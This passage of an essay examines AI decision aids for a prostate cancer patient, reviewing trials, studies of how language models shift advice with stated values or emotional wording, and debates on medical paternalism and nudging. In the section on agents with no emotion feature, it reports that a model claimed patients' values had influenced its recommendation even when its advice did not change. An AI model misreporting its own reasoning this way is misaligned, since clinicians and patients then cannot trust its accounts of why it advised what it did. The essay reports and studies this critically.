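Decision aids can do little for patients who don't open them, and some people don't want the information at all. *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an analysis of 92 studies with 564,497 participants, in which about a third of people avoided medical information.

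The trials support part of the objection. Decision aids clearly improve patients' knowledge, but patients who use them can still misunderstand something important. After using the German aid, 43% of men knew that waiting a few months to decide would do little or no harm to most men's chances of survival, up from 23%. Most still didn't know this, which is the fact Alan most needs at two in the morning.

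The men did worse afterwards on one question. The share who knew that surgery is more likely than radiotherapy to cause leaking urine fell from 59% to 34%. The videos gave figures for severe leakage of 9 in 100 after surgery and 4 to 6 in 100 after radiotherapy, and Karschuck and colleagues think many men considered the difference unimportant. A plain sentence saying that surgery causes more leakage, followed by the figures, would have served these men better, even if they had understood the numbers and judged them for themselves.

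Simplifying a decision aid has limited benefit. In *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, men who received a simple aid were more interested in sharing the decision, and in less aggressive treatment, than men who received a complex one. Both differences disappeared after the men saw their urologists, and the two groups did not differ in treatment or anxiety. An agent that helps Alan work out what he wants may therefore achieve little unless his urologist also hears it and takes it into account.

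Tinghög and colleagues propose a remedy they call affective paternalism. Doctors would help patients face and reinterpret frightening information, and would present risks so that patients feel the difference between a large one and a small one. This may well help people who freeze at the word "cancer". But the researchers argue for the approach rather than test it in a trial, and it requires someone to decide when a patient's feelings are out of proportion, for which there is no agreed method. A values exercise avoids this problem because patients say how much each outcome matters to them and their answers are accepted.

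### Trials of aids that hold a conversation

The Cochrane search ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the review can't show how well a conversational agent asks about values. Its trials also didn't compare asking patients how they feel with inferring it. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues found relatively little research on generative AI tools that patients themselves use to make decisions (*Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, 2026). The first randomised trials are small, with mixed results.

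In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT before their appointment, after it, or not at all. Decisional conflict was the same in all three groups, straight afterwards and three months later, but it was already low, which left little room for improvement. Patients asked ChatGPT whatever they liked about their main concern, and it was not set up to ask them what mattered to them, so the trial tested it more as a source of answers than as a decision aid.

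*Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)* (Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that tailored its information to the goals of patients with hip or knee arthritis. In a preliminary analysis of 51 patients, those who used the chatbot scored 8 out of 100 for feeling unclear about their values, compared with 23 for the others. That difference is about twice the average effect in the Cochrane review, but the real effect could be much smaller, because the analysis included so few patients and several outcomes only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also measured anxiety, but their preliminary report gives no result for it.

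*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* describes a pilot trial of a chatbot for people considering genetic tests for hereditary cancer. Average decisional conflict was 33 out of 100 with the chatbot and 53 without it, and regret was about half as high with the chatbot. Knowledge changed little in either group. The chatbot may have helped people in a way that a knowledge test doesn't measure, but it may also have made them more comfortable with a decision they understood no better.

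According to The ASCO Post, a cancer news publication, a larger trial of 268 men awaiting surgery for prostate cancer did find that those who received AI-assisted communication were less anxious than those who received the standard kind. The men had already chosen surgery, so the trial shows that AI can help calm a man like Alan after his decision, but not how it would affect the decision itself.

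The agent most like Alan's is MedEduChat, which can read a patient's medical record and answer questions about prostate cancer. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use it, but its 15 patients and three clinicians were too few to show whether it helps patients choose better.

Some evidence also suggests that a knowledgeable model isn't enough. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave people medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a language model or any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who chose their own sources. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are much weaker than today's, but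 they already had the knowledge, and it got lost in their conversations with users. Better questions from the model might have helped, and newer models may ask them, but they would also need to act on the answers.

AI might also improve decision aids that don't involve conversation. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues compared education alone with an aid that predicted each patient's surgical risks and benefits from their health data and guided them through questions about their preferences. LER Magazine's *AI “Digital Twins” Help Patients Make Smarter Decisions About Knee Surgery* reports that patients who used the aid made better decisions, regretted them less and had better knee function months later. Few trials in this field show a health benefit, as most measure only what patients know, feel and choose. The trial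 had more than 200 participants, but it can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the questions about preferences.

A randomised trial listed in the MedPath trial directory is testing conversation more directly. It compares a standard decision aid and ordinary educational material with Nathan, an online simulated human from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that talks with men about whether to have a PSA test. The trial will help show whether the conversation adds anything to the aid. To find out whether reading emotions adds anything to asking, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same agent, one that only asks patients what matters to them and one that also infers what they feel. They would have to measure how well patients' choices matched their informed values, as well as how the patients felt.

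## How language models respond to a patient's stated values and to a patient's tone

Asking Alan what matters to him helps only if the agent uses his answer. If he says he would rather live with a small cancer than leak urine for years, the agent's advice should move away from surgery, which caused the most leakage in ProtecT. If he sends the same facts and wishes twice, once calmly and once in a panic, the advice should stay the same unless the panicked version contains new information about his health or values.

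Most of these agents run on language models, which researchers have tested in two ways. Value tests check whether the advice changes when the patient states different wishes, and wording tests check whether it stays the same when only the way the patient writes changes.

### When the patient states a value

For *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the physician Sanjay Basu started with 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Software turned a few into short case descriptions, and he used two of them. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

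Basu gave four models two cases, each in 13 versions. One version stated no preference, and each of the others added a statement from the patient. These 12 statements formed six pairs of opposites. In one pair, the patient said either that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or that they wanted to live as long as possible even with a heavy burden of treatment. The other pairs covered risk, cost, natural remedies, how much the patient could cope with, and whether they wanted to hear every option or be told what to do.

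The models were instructed to include any stated preferences in their reasoning. Each model recommended a treatment, rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and reported whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation. The table gives the average results. Only eight of the 12 statements should have made the advice more or less aggressive, so the last column is out of eight.

| Model | Rating with no values stated | Average shift when the patient stated a value | Share of the largest possible shift | Shifts in the expected direction |
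|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 13% | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 27% | 8 of 8 |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Basu warns that a doctor who reads that the model considered the patient's wishes may not notice that its advice has hardly changed.

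His text gives the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't match his tables. The largest possible shift is 4 points, from 1 to 5, so shifts of 0.5 and 1.1 points are 13% and 27% of the maximum. He seems to have divided by 4 twice to get the lower figures.

The 13% to 27% range understates how responsive the models were, because the averages include four statements that gave them no reason to change how aggressive their advice was. Without those statements, the range is roughly 17% to 30%. The scale also left some models little room to move down. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so they could rise by three points but fall by only one. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible, both rose by two points on average. When the patient put quality of life first, Claude fell by half a point and Gemini didn't move.

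It is also unclear how far the advice should have moved. Few doctors would go from the most cautious treatment to the most aggressive one, a shift of four points, because of a single sentence. Basu didn't have doctors answer the same cases, so his study can't show whether a shift of one point is too small.

A model's default advice may matter more to patients than how it responds to what they say. With no values stated, GPT-5.2 and Claude differed by 1.5 points, more than the average effect of anything the patient said. GPT-5.2 also gave more aggressive advice for the heart patient (4) than for the cancer patient (3), while Claude rated its advice 2 for both. If Alan is too embarrassed to mention his worries about sex and continence, his advice will depend on the default of whichever company's model his hospital bought.

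Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. With the original instructions, the rating moved in the expected direction for four of the eight statements. Two of the changes raised this to five. One made the model score each treatment against several criteria, much as decision analysis does with patients. The other made it report its own default leanings before giving advice.

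The most obvious fix was to have the model list the patient's values before making a recommendation, and this slightly reduced the average shift. Another change had the model audit its first answer as a clinical ethicist would. This couldn't have made a difference, because Basu recorded the audit without letting the model revise its advice. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect. Basu suggests that developers may have to change how they train the models.

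An agent could also avoid the problem by leaving the weighing to a values exercise, whose result depends only on Alan's own ratings.

Basu describes the study as a pilot. It has two cases, one answer per condition, and ratings that the models gave to their own advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares models with doctors, which Basu's study does not. Each case states what the patient or surrogate wants and offers two plausible recommendations, and both the models and a panel of US physicians choose between them. The paper leaves for later research whether a model can adopt different values on request, as Alan would need it to.

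### When only the wording changes

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to changes in the wording of medical cases, with physicians for comparison. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,954 cases from four sources, including exam questions, posts on a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, and messages from cancer patients. Some rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender. Others changed the tone, but only in the Reddit posts and cancer messages.

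One kind of tone rewrite made the patient sound more emotional by adding words like "really" and "very", at most two per sentence. For example, it changed a woman's statement that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezed to say that they "really sometimes hurt". The other kind made the patient sound unsure by adding words like "maybe" and "I think".

Five models and ten physicians answered three yes-or-no questions about each case they saw: whether the patient should manage at home, whether someone should see the patient in person, and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or something similar. The physicians contributed 7,356 annotations. Three physicians read each version of a case, and none read more than one version of the same case. The majority verdict on the original case counted as the correct answer for every version.

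On the original cases GPT-4o did slightly better than the physicians, at 91.7% against 90.5%. Emotional wording then lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points. The 91.7% includes exam questions that nobody rewrote for tone, so it is safer to look at each source separately, but the drop is about the same:

| Source | GPT-4o, original → emotional | Physicians, original → emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 89.9% → 79.8% | 88.1% → 83.1% |
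| Cancer messages | 90.8% → 80.5% | 89.9% → 85.0% |

The physicians' accuracy also fell, by about half as much. Some of that drop is probably unrelated to tone, because each physician's own vote counted towards the right answer on the original cases, which raised their scores there but not on the rewritten versions.

Rewriting a message might also change its medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases on which the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. Across all the rewrites, including those of gender, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on these cases, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6. The 0.8 is partly built into the selection, because the researchers had kept only the cases on which the physicians as a group had not moved. It therefore can't show that physicians ignore tone, but it does show that models changed their answers where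 the physicians' majority did not. The effect was larger for tone alone. These are the results on whether someone should see the patient in person:

| | Original → emotional | Original → unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 93.9% → 94.8% | 94.4% → 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 86.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8% → 85.5% | 87.6% → 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% → 77.7% | 93.0% → 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.6% → 61.2% | 83.0% → 61.2% |
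| MedGemma-27B | 72.4% → 73.0% | 72.1% → 74.6% |

MedGemma hardly changed, but it was wrong in more than a quarter of these cases to begin with.

The selection also removed many cases. The physicians' verdict on whether the patient could manage at home differed between the original and the emotional version in 59 of 223 cases. Some of those differences are ordinary disagreement, since different physicians read the two versions. In others, the physicians may have learned something from the new wording, because a pain that "really" hurts may be a worse pain.

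Hedged wording led the models to recommend too much care in some cases and too little in others. When a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch worded the same message slightly less certainly, all five models switched from recommending no test or referral to recommending one. Another patient, who had cancer, had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. When the message described "some difficulty" and asked if this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any tests, though the physicians thought the patient needed both. An anxious patient who hedges could therefore get unnecessary tests or miss necessary ones.

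Alan's message is much more emotional than these rewrites, and his decision is of a different kind. A patient's tone shouldn't affect whether stomach pain needs a scan, but Alan's dread may well affect which of three reasonable treatments suits him, if it reflects what he values. "I want the thing out of me" expresses both an emotion and a preference, so a test that treats any change in advice as an error could penalize a sensible response. A fair wording test for him would use pairs of messages that differ in emotion but state the same preferences.

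*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern in older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. It compared four models with 36 medical students on the same three questions, using 800 case descriptions. The students' answers appeared more stable than the models' when the researchers changed the patient's gender or writing style. The researchers removed conditions tied to one sex, so the cases did not include prostate cancer.

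The study's measure of stability, mutual information, makes this result hard to interpret. This is how much knowing a model's answer to the original case reduces uncertainty about its answer to the rewritten one. If a model advised every patient against managing at home, there would be no uncertainty to reduce, so it would score zero, the lowest possible, although its answers never changed. The models in the study came close to this because they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests. The 2026 benchmark avoids the problem by counting right and wrong answers.

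The researchers also had GPT-4 act out a conversation between a doctor and a patient, using the facts of a case, and then summarise it. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home more than 30% more often than students who read the original descriptions, and recommended tests and referrals about 20% less often. The models' recommendations were mostly similar for both. An agent that condenses Alan's messages into a note for his urologist could therefore influence his treatment without recommending anything, for example by leaving out how frightened he was or what he was frightened of.

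Clinicians' notes about Alan can also influence his agent, which reads them. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) points out that most tests of bias in medical language models have changed the patient's age, race or gender, and instead examines stigmatising language in clinical notes. If a nurse had described Alan as "difficult" or "demanding", the agent would have that description before he typed anything.

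### Hopeful and doubtful questions

A frightened patient may also ask a different question from a calm one. Alan could ask whether surgery works for prostate cancer or whether it doesn't, and the same evidence applies to both questions.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments. The two questions in a pair were worded differently but came with the same summaries of the relevant clinical trials. In some pairs, one question asked how effective a treatment was and the other asked how ineffective it was. In others, one question quoted a friend who said the treatment had worked great, and the other quoted a friend who said it hadn't worked. A separate model then judged whether each answer described the treatment's effect as higher, lower, the same or uncertain compared with the alternative.

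Two answers to the same hopeful question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one answer was to a hopeful question and the other to a doubtful one. So the framing added about four disagreements per 100 pairs to the 24 that occurred when the question didn't change. Some of those 24 may be errors by the judging model.

Four in 100 is a small effect, but it grew in conversation. The researchers wrote four-message exchanges in which the patient asks about a treatment, mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials, seeks confirmation and finally announces a decision. Agreement was 78.4% when both conversations in a pair were hopeful and 70.7% when one was hopeful and the other doubtful. The gap widened over the conversation for most of the models, though not for GPT-5.1. An hour-long conversation between Alan and an agent at night is more like these exchanges than like a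 single question.

The models were not measurably more sensitive to framing when the question used plain language, such as "womb cancer", than when it used the technical name. This may be because the researchers supplied the same trial summaries each time. An agent that searches for evidence itself might find different studies depending on the patient's wording.

Yun and colleagues note that their questions, including the doubtful ones, leave out emotional expression. Their study shows only that a model can interpret the same evidence differently depending on what the patient seems to expect. Fear often comes with an expectation. For example, a man who is sure that surveillance will fail will tend to ask how dangerous it is.

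### Physicians and irritable patients

Emotion might sway doctors just as much. The physicians in the wording tests are a limited comparison because they read text and never met a patient. *When emergency physicians meet patients displaying irritable behaviours*, by Isbell, Liu and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to a real encounter. In 2022, 134 experienced emergency physicians each assessed four simulated patients. They looked at a health record, watched a video of the patient and saw examination results, then ordered tests, made clinical decisions and gave a diagnosis.

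Trained actors played the patients, and each could play the same patient calmly or irritably. According to UMass Amherst, the lead researcher's university, they gave exactly the same medical details either way. Each physician saw both calm and irritable patients. Some patients' records also mentioned a history of mental illness.

The physicians felt angrier, more anxious, more tired and less empathetic with the irritable patients. They also judged these patients to be worse at describing their history, more likely to be exaggerating their pain and less likely to follow treatment. Physicians who find uncertainty stressful reacted more strongly. A history of mental illness made little difference to these feelings and judgments. Yet the researchers found no effect on the physicians' clinical decisions, behaviour or diagnoses.

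This suggests that trained people can react strongly to a patient and still do the same things for them, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. The physicians knew they were in a study and had no other patients waiting. Finding no effect among 134 physicians doesn't rule out a small one. Earlier experiments found that doctors in training made less accurate diagnoses when a case described the patient as difficult. Doctors who think a patient is exaggerating may also treat that patient differently later, which a single simulated visit can't show. Isbell and colleagues warn that these reactions could damage trust and communication.

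There is also evidence that clinicians' replies vary with how patients write. Medical Economics reports an analysis of 3.6 million messages that patients sent to primary care clinicians in one US health system. Clinicians replied personally to 38.7% of the messages that opened with the clinician's last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. The greeting may not have caused the difference, since patients who use a clinician's name may know that clinician better or have a different kind of request. But a hospital shouldn't assume that the human service an agent replaces treats every message alike.

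Irritability also differs from the emotional and hesitant wording used to test models, so these studies can't show whether doctors or models are more consistent in general. A direct comparison would give both the same patient, with the same facts, in several emotional states. The 2026 benchmark comes closest to this, and in it the models changed their answers more than the doctors did.

### An agent with no emotion feature

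In the wording tests, the models' advice changed with the patient's tone, even though the models had no camera, no emotion label and no instruction to respond to feelings. This happened because a language model's output depends on every word it receives, including words that only express worry.

So a hospital could truthfully tell Alan that its agent doesn't detect emotions, and the agent might still advise him differently because he is frightened. Probably nobody would notice. A clinician can read and question EmoMed's one-word label. Without such a label, someone could detect the effect only by comparing Alan's answer with the one a calmer man would have received, and Alan sees only his own.

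Asking the agent why it gave its advice wouldn't reliably reveal the effect either. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2 reported in every trial with a stated value that the patient's values had influenced its recommendation. But when the patient said that cost was no concern, its rating didn't change in either case. If a model can misreport the influence of values it was told to consider, its account is poor evidence of whether a tone nobody mentioned affected its advice.

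This also complicates the trial that would compare an agent that only asks patients what matters to them with one that also infers what they feel. Patients' emotions would influence the first agent too, so the trial would measure the effect of adding emotion detection to a system that already responds to emotion in ways its developers may not have measured.

All of the models in these studies are older than the best ones now in use, and newer ones may be steadier, just as larger ones were in *DischargeSim*. But Yun and colleagues found the framing effect in all eight of their models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much more capable than GPT-4o. A hospital would have to test the agent it uses, because developers update their models often and a published result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

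The hospital could test the agent with Alan's record and calm, frightened, hesitant and irritable versions of his message, all containing the same facts and stated preferences. It would send each version many times and record how often the agent recommended surgery, which figures it mentioned first and how often it alerted a nurse. The hospital might want the alerts to differ between versions. Repeating the calm version would show how much the answers vary when the message stays the same.

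Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent recommended surgery in 2 of 20 answers to the calm version and 9 of 20 answers to the frightened one. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100, so the hospital could be fairly confident that the frightened tone had made a difference. It could then keep the tone calm and change the preference, with Alan saying in one version that he most fears leaking urine and in another that he most fears the cancer spreading. If the recommendations hardly changed, the agent would be responding more to his tone than to his stated preference.

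The hospital couldn't tell from the counts whether 2 or 9 was the better number, or whether the difference amounted to steering. Having several urologists answer the same messages would at least show whether the agent was reacting to something doctors would also consider.

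## When responding to emotion supports a choice and when it steers it

Steering means moving a patient towards an option by means that do not serve his own informed judgement. A doctor who corrects a patient's false belief also influences his choice, but in a way that serves his judgement. So if a hospital found that its agent recommended surgery to frightened men more often than to calm ones, it still wouldn't know whether the agent had steered anyone. Doctors and philosophers argued about where to draw the line between these kinds of influence long before medical agents existed, mostly in debates about paternalism.

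### The case against doctors who know best

For most of the history of medicine, doctors treated a patient's fear as a reason to tell him less. Writing in the 1970s in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (Katz and Holder), Jay Katz quotes Hippocrates's advice to work calmly while "concealing most things from the patient". Most doctors of his own time, Katz wrote, still believed that patients "must be guided past childish fears into rational therapy". Katz wanted doctors to talk with their patients instead. In *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*, a review of Katz's book of that name, Johnson explains that silence had protected doctors' authority and left patients to give in or rebel without a word.

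Katz also thought the courts gave patients too little protection. An American patient who sued over an undisclosed risk had to show that a prudent person in his position would have refused the treatment. Katz objected that the right to choose may be precisely the right to be an "unreasonable" person. On his view, if Alan wants surgery for a reason few other men would share, that doesn't count against his choice.

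Buchanan (1978), in *Medical Paternalism*, argued against letting doctors withhold bad news to spare patients harm. To justify withholding it, a doctor would have to know that telling the patient would do more harm than not telling him, and few doctors know enough about a patient's life to judge that.

Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, sets out John Stuart Mill's argument against interfering with people for their own good:

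1. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who wants to restrain a person has to justify it.
2. Some choices affect only the person who makes them, so protecting others can't be the justification.
3. That leaves the person's own good.
4. Forcing people for their own good either fails to help them or does more harm than good.
5. So a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Mill supported it by saying that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Alan knows better than his urologist what a working day in pads would mean to him. But critics replied that Mill had no proof that people always know their own interests. Mill himself made an exception for irrevocable decisions about what will suit a person in the distant future, and having one's prostate removed is such a decision.

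Dworkin concludes that premise 4 supports only a presumption against paternalism, which evidence could overturn. He finds a stronger argument elsewhere in Mill. There, Mill argues that choosing for oneself is good whatever one chooses, because it is part of being an independent person. This argument doesn't depend on patients choosing well.

Dworkin accepts the kinds of paternalism that rational people would agree to in advance, as they might buy insurance against their own mistakes. He also requires anyone who interferes to meet a heavy burden of proof and to use the least restrictive method that works, even if it costs more. Dworkin was writing about laws, but both requirements make sense for an agent trying to protect Alan from his fear.

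### The case for some influence

Few people now defend lying to patients, but many defend gentler kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (also by Dworkin) discusses nudges, which are ways of presenting options that predictably change what people choose without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. The defence of nudging runs roughly like this:

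1. People make predictable mistakes, such as sticking with whatever option is the default.
2. Every way of presenting options makes some choices more likely than others.
3. A nudge leaves every option open and aims at the person's own goals.
4. So whoever presents the options should do it in the way that best helps people reach their own goals.

Premise 1 is well supported, though nudgers may exaggerate how often people are mistaken. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein grants that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, so he wants them to stay free to refuse. That freedom is worth less to someone who doesn't know about the nudge. In one experiment, a painting of a pair of eyes above an office coffee machine made workers pay for more of their coffee, though most hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying. A patient who doesn't know that an agent chose its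 words to calm him is in a similar position.

Premise 2 is true, but it doesn't justify every presentation. Someone has to decide whether Alan reads the death rates or the spread rates first, though an agent could show both together or ask him which he wants first.

Premise 3 is weakest in Alan's case. A company that enrols its staff in a pension by default can assume that nearly all of them want money in old age. Men with low-risk prostate cancer don't share a goal that settles the treatment, because some care most about the cancer spreading and others about sex. A nudge towards surveillance would help some of them get what they want and work against others, so an adviser can't know that it serves Alan without finding out what he values.

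People are also poor judges of which nudges are manipulative. The encyclopedia describes experiments in which people on the political left supported a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed it when it served a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse. Likewise, a urologist who favours surveillance may see an agent as supportive if it calms men into declining surgery, while a surgeon may see the same agent as manipulative.

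Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, defend a doctor's influence differently. Their "informative" doctor supplies facts and carries out whatever the patient selects. This works if patients already know what they value, but their values are often half-formed and conflicting. An "interpretive" doctor helps the patient work out what she wants, suggests the treatment that fits, and leaves the decision to her.

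Their example is a woman of 43 with breast cancer, recently divorced and back at work. The interpretive doctor tells her that fighting the cancer matters to her, but so do her self-image and her time outside hospital. He suggests radiotherapy without chemotherapy, asks "Do I understand you?" and offers to talk again in a few days. A paternalistic doctor with the same patient recommends chemotherapy, on the ground that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. (The medical advice is decades old, but the contrast between the doctors still holds.)

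The interpretive doctor might be wrong about her. He says she has too many new preoccupations for months of chemotherapy, but a woman whose marriage has just ended might want every treatment there is. He could be presenting his own view as hers, and she might be too tired or too polite to correct him. Her main protections are that he asks whether he has understood her and leaves a few days before their next conversation.

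An agent could do the same for Alan by writing, "It sounds as if you could live with the tumour if you were sure nobody would miss a change. Is that right?" That invites him to correct it. If the agent silently drew the same conclusion from his tone and then recommended surveillance, it would take on the doctor's power to interpret without giving Alan the chance to answer.

### Values built into the machine

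McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warned that AI systems that recommend treatments could bring back paternalism if they contain fixed and hidden value judgements. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how Watson took details from a cancer patient's record and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

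That measure puts the absence of cancer above everything else, even though it sounds medically neutral. A system would put surgery first if it ranked Alan's options by how rarely the cancer spread in ProtecT, radiotherapy first if it ranked them by how few men needed pads, and surveillance first if it ranked them by how many men kept their erections. All three lists would be accurate, but whoever chose the measure would have made a decision that belongs to Alan.

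Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that Watson only advises and that the doctor and patient still decide. He adds that software could fit advice to a patient's values better than an overworked oncologist can, and that framing by human doctors should have worried us all along. He is right about framing, but his point about values describes what such systems might do, and the models in Basu's study hardly changed their recommendations when patients stated their values. Limiting software to advice also protects patients less than it seems to, because a patient who sees one option in green and another in red may feel that someone has already decided.

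Di Nucci also worries that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. Including the patient's emotions would make this worse. If an agent ranked surgery first partly because Alan sounded terrified, his urologist couldn't tell how much of the ranking came from the biopsy and how much from Alan's fear. The agent could avoid this by giving the medical comparison separately from its view of what matters to Alan.

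Language models can also influence what a patient values. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, favour using them in the consent process. They think people normally decide with help from others, and a model could help patients make vague values more precise. They suggest that a doctor talk to the patient first, let him question a model at home for as long as he likes, then read the model's report and go over whatever remains unclear. But they warn that the model's questions could suggest how much of one good a patient should give up for another before he has decided this himself.

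For example, an agent could ask Alan how much leaking he would accept to halve his risk of spread, or how much risk of spread he would accept to keep control of his bladder. Both questions are fair, but one takes surgery as the starting point and the other takes no surgery. If Alan has never thought about this tradeoff, whichever question comes first may shape his answer. Allen and colleagues recommend that the model offer several ways of weighing the values and ask patients to explain their own reasoning.

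Asking patients about their values is therefore not automatically safe, even though it avoids the errors of affect recognition. An agent that chose its question based on how frightened Alan seemed could shape his values and then correctly report that its advice matched them.

### How detecting fear could widen soft paternalism

Soft paternalism applies only to choices that are not, in the words of Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998), "substantially voluntary". An agent that detects emotions could bring a great many patients under it:

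1. An adviser may interfere with a choice that is not substantially voluntary.
2. Strong fear can make a choice less than voluntary.
3. The agent has detected fear in this patient.
4. So the agent may interfere with his choice.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 is only that fear can have this effect, and premise 3 doesn't establish that it has. But the argument is tempting for designers because they may have a fear score and no measure of voluntariness. If half of a detector's alerts were wrong, as in the invented example, the agent could interfere with many people who weren't in marked distress. Better detection wouldn't solve the problem, because the average man who began the German decision aid was distressed enough for guidelines to recommend support. An agent that took this much distress as a sign of impaired judgement would doubt the judgement of the average man with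 this diagnosis.

*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) argues that AI systems can practise every traditional kind of paternalism. Hofmann rejects an earlier claim that health apps could hardly practise soft paternalism because they could not check whether a user was choosing autonomously. A modern system can ask questions to see whether the patient has understood the options. This ability is useful, and it suggests that the agent should check whether the patient understands rather than whether they are afraid.

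Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge shows where soft paternalism has to stop. A bystander who can't warn him may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know, a soft paternalist lets him cross. Telling the man about the damage is enough to end his ignorance, but Alan could learn every figure in ProtecT and still be afraid. An agent that waits until he sounds calm before accepting his choice could hold him back indefinitely, which in practice would be hard paternalism.

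So the check should end once Alan can say what each option involves and why he prefers his choice, however he sounds. Fear can also push a patient towards the option doctors favour, as with the heart pump. An agent designed to catch mistakes might never question a man who chose surveillance because he was terrified of the anaesthetic.

### Whether a machine's influence differs in kind

Opponents of emotion reading object that machines, unlike clinicians, do it continuously, at scale and unnoticed. They could say the same of a machine's influence. Allen and colleagues answer that somebody always has to present information in some order, and that doctors aren't neutral either. Small gifts from drug companies affect what doctors prescribe, and doctors who earn a fee for each procedure have a reason to do more.

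It is partly true that the agent's influence never stops. Alan may see his urologist for a quarter of an hour, but he could talk to the agent on each of the ten nights before his appointment. Small pushes might add up. For most of the models that Yun and colleagues tested, the effect of hopeful and doubtful questions grew over a conversation. But a worried spouse can also influence him every night, and frequent conversations also let the agent help him more, for example by asking on several different days whether his answer has changed.

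Scale makes a clearer difference between urologists and an agent. Suppose every urologist in a country influences 5 patients in 100, with half of the urologists steering them towards surgery and half towards surveillance. The total number of operations stays the same, and a man who doubts his urologist can see another one. If every hospital uses the same agent and it steers 5 patients in 100 towards surveillance, it moves 500 of every 10,000 patients in the same direction, and a second opinion from that agent won't help them. The direction may also suit whoever pays for the agent. A hospital that earns money from operations would prefer errors towards surgery, while a health service with a fixed budget would prefer errors towards the less expensive option.

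An AI agent's influence is hard for the patient to notice but easier for others to detect. Everyone who reads a waiting-room poster sees the same message, and any of them can complain about it. If an agent rewords its advice to suit Alan's fear, only he sees that version, and he has nothing to compare it with. Hofmann quotes the term "hypernudge" for influence that software tailors to each person. But a hospital can keep everything its agent writes and test the agent with thousands of invented patients. An ordinary consultation is harder to inspect, because usually nobody records the doctor's tone, and doctors often don't recognise their own biases.

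Hofmann adds that algorithmic paternalism seems to have no "pater", meaning no person who intends it. That's true of some effects, such as a model reacting to the word "really". But a developer who instructs the agent to calm anxious patients does intend the calming, even if nobody foresaw that fewer patients would choose surgery.

Hofmann doesn't think AI paternalism is wholly new, though he calls it unusually pervasive, complex and obscure. I think this is about right. Machines and clinicians influence people in much the same ways, through the order of options, emphasis, tone and defaults. But with a machine, the patient is less able to detect the influence and the hospital is more able to, so the hospital ought to do the checking.

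The size of the effect in real treatment decisions is much less certain. Hofmann says evidence of AI's ability to nudge people is growing, but he doesn't say how far it moves patients. The best guide is the experiment by Bell and colleagues, in which a different label and a set of risk charts more than halved the share of men choosing immediate treatment. It involved neither AI nor real patients, but it suggests that an agent could change many choices with only ordinary words and charts. The charts also told the men more about the risks, so the fall may have been an improvement, but the number of men who chose treatment doesn't show whether it was.

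### A trial that could tell help from steering

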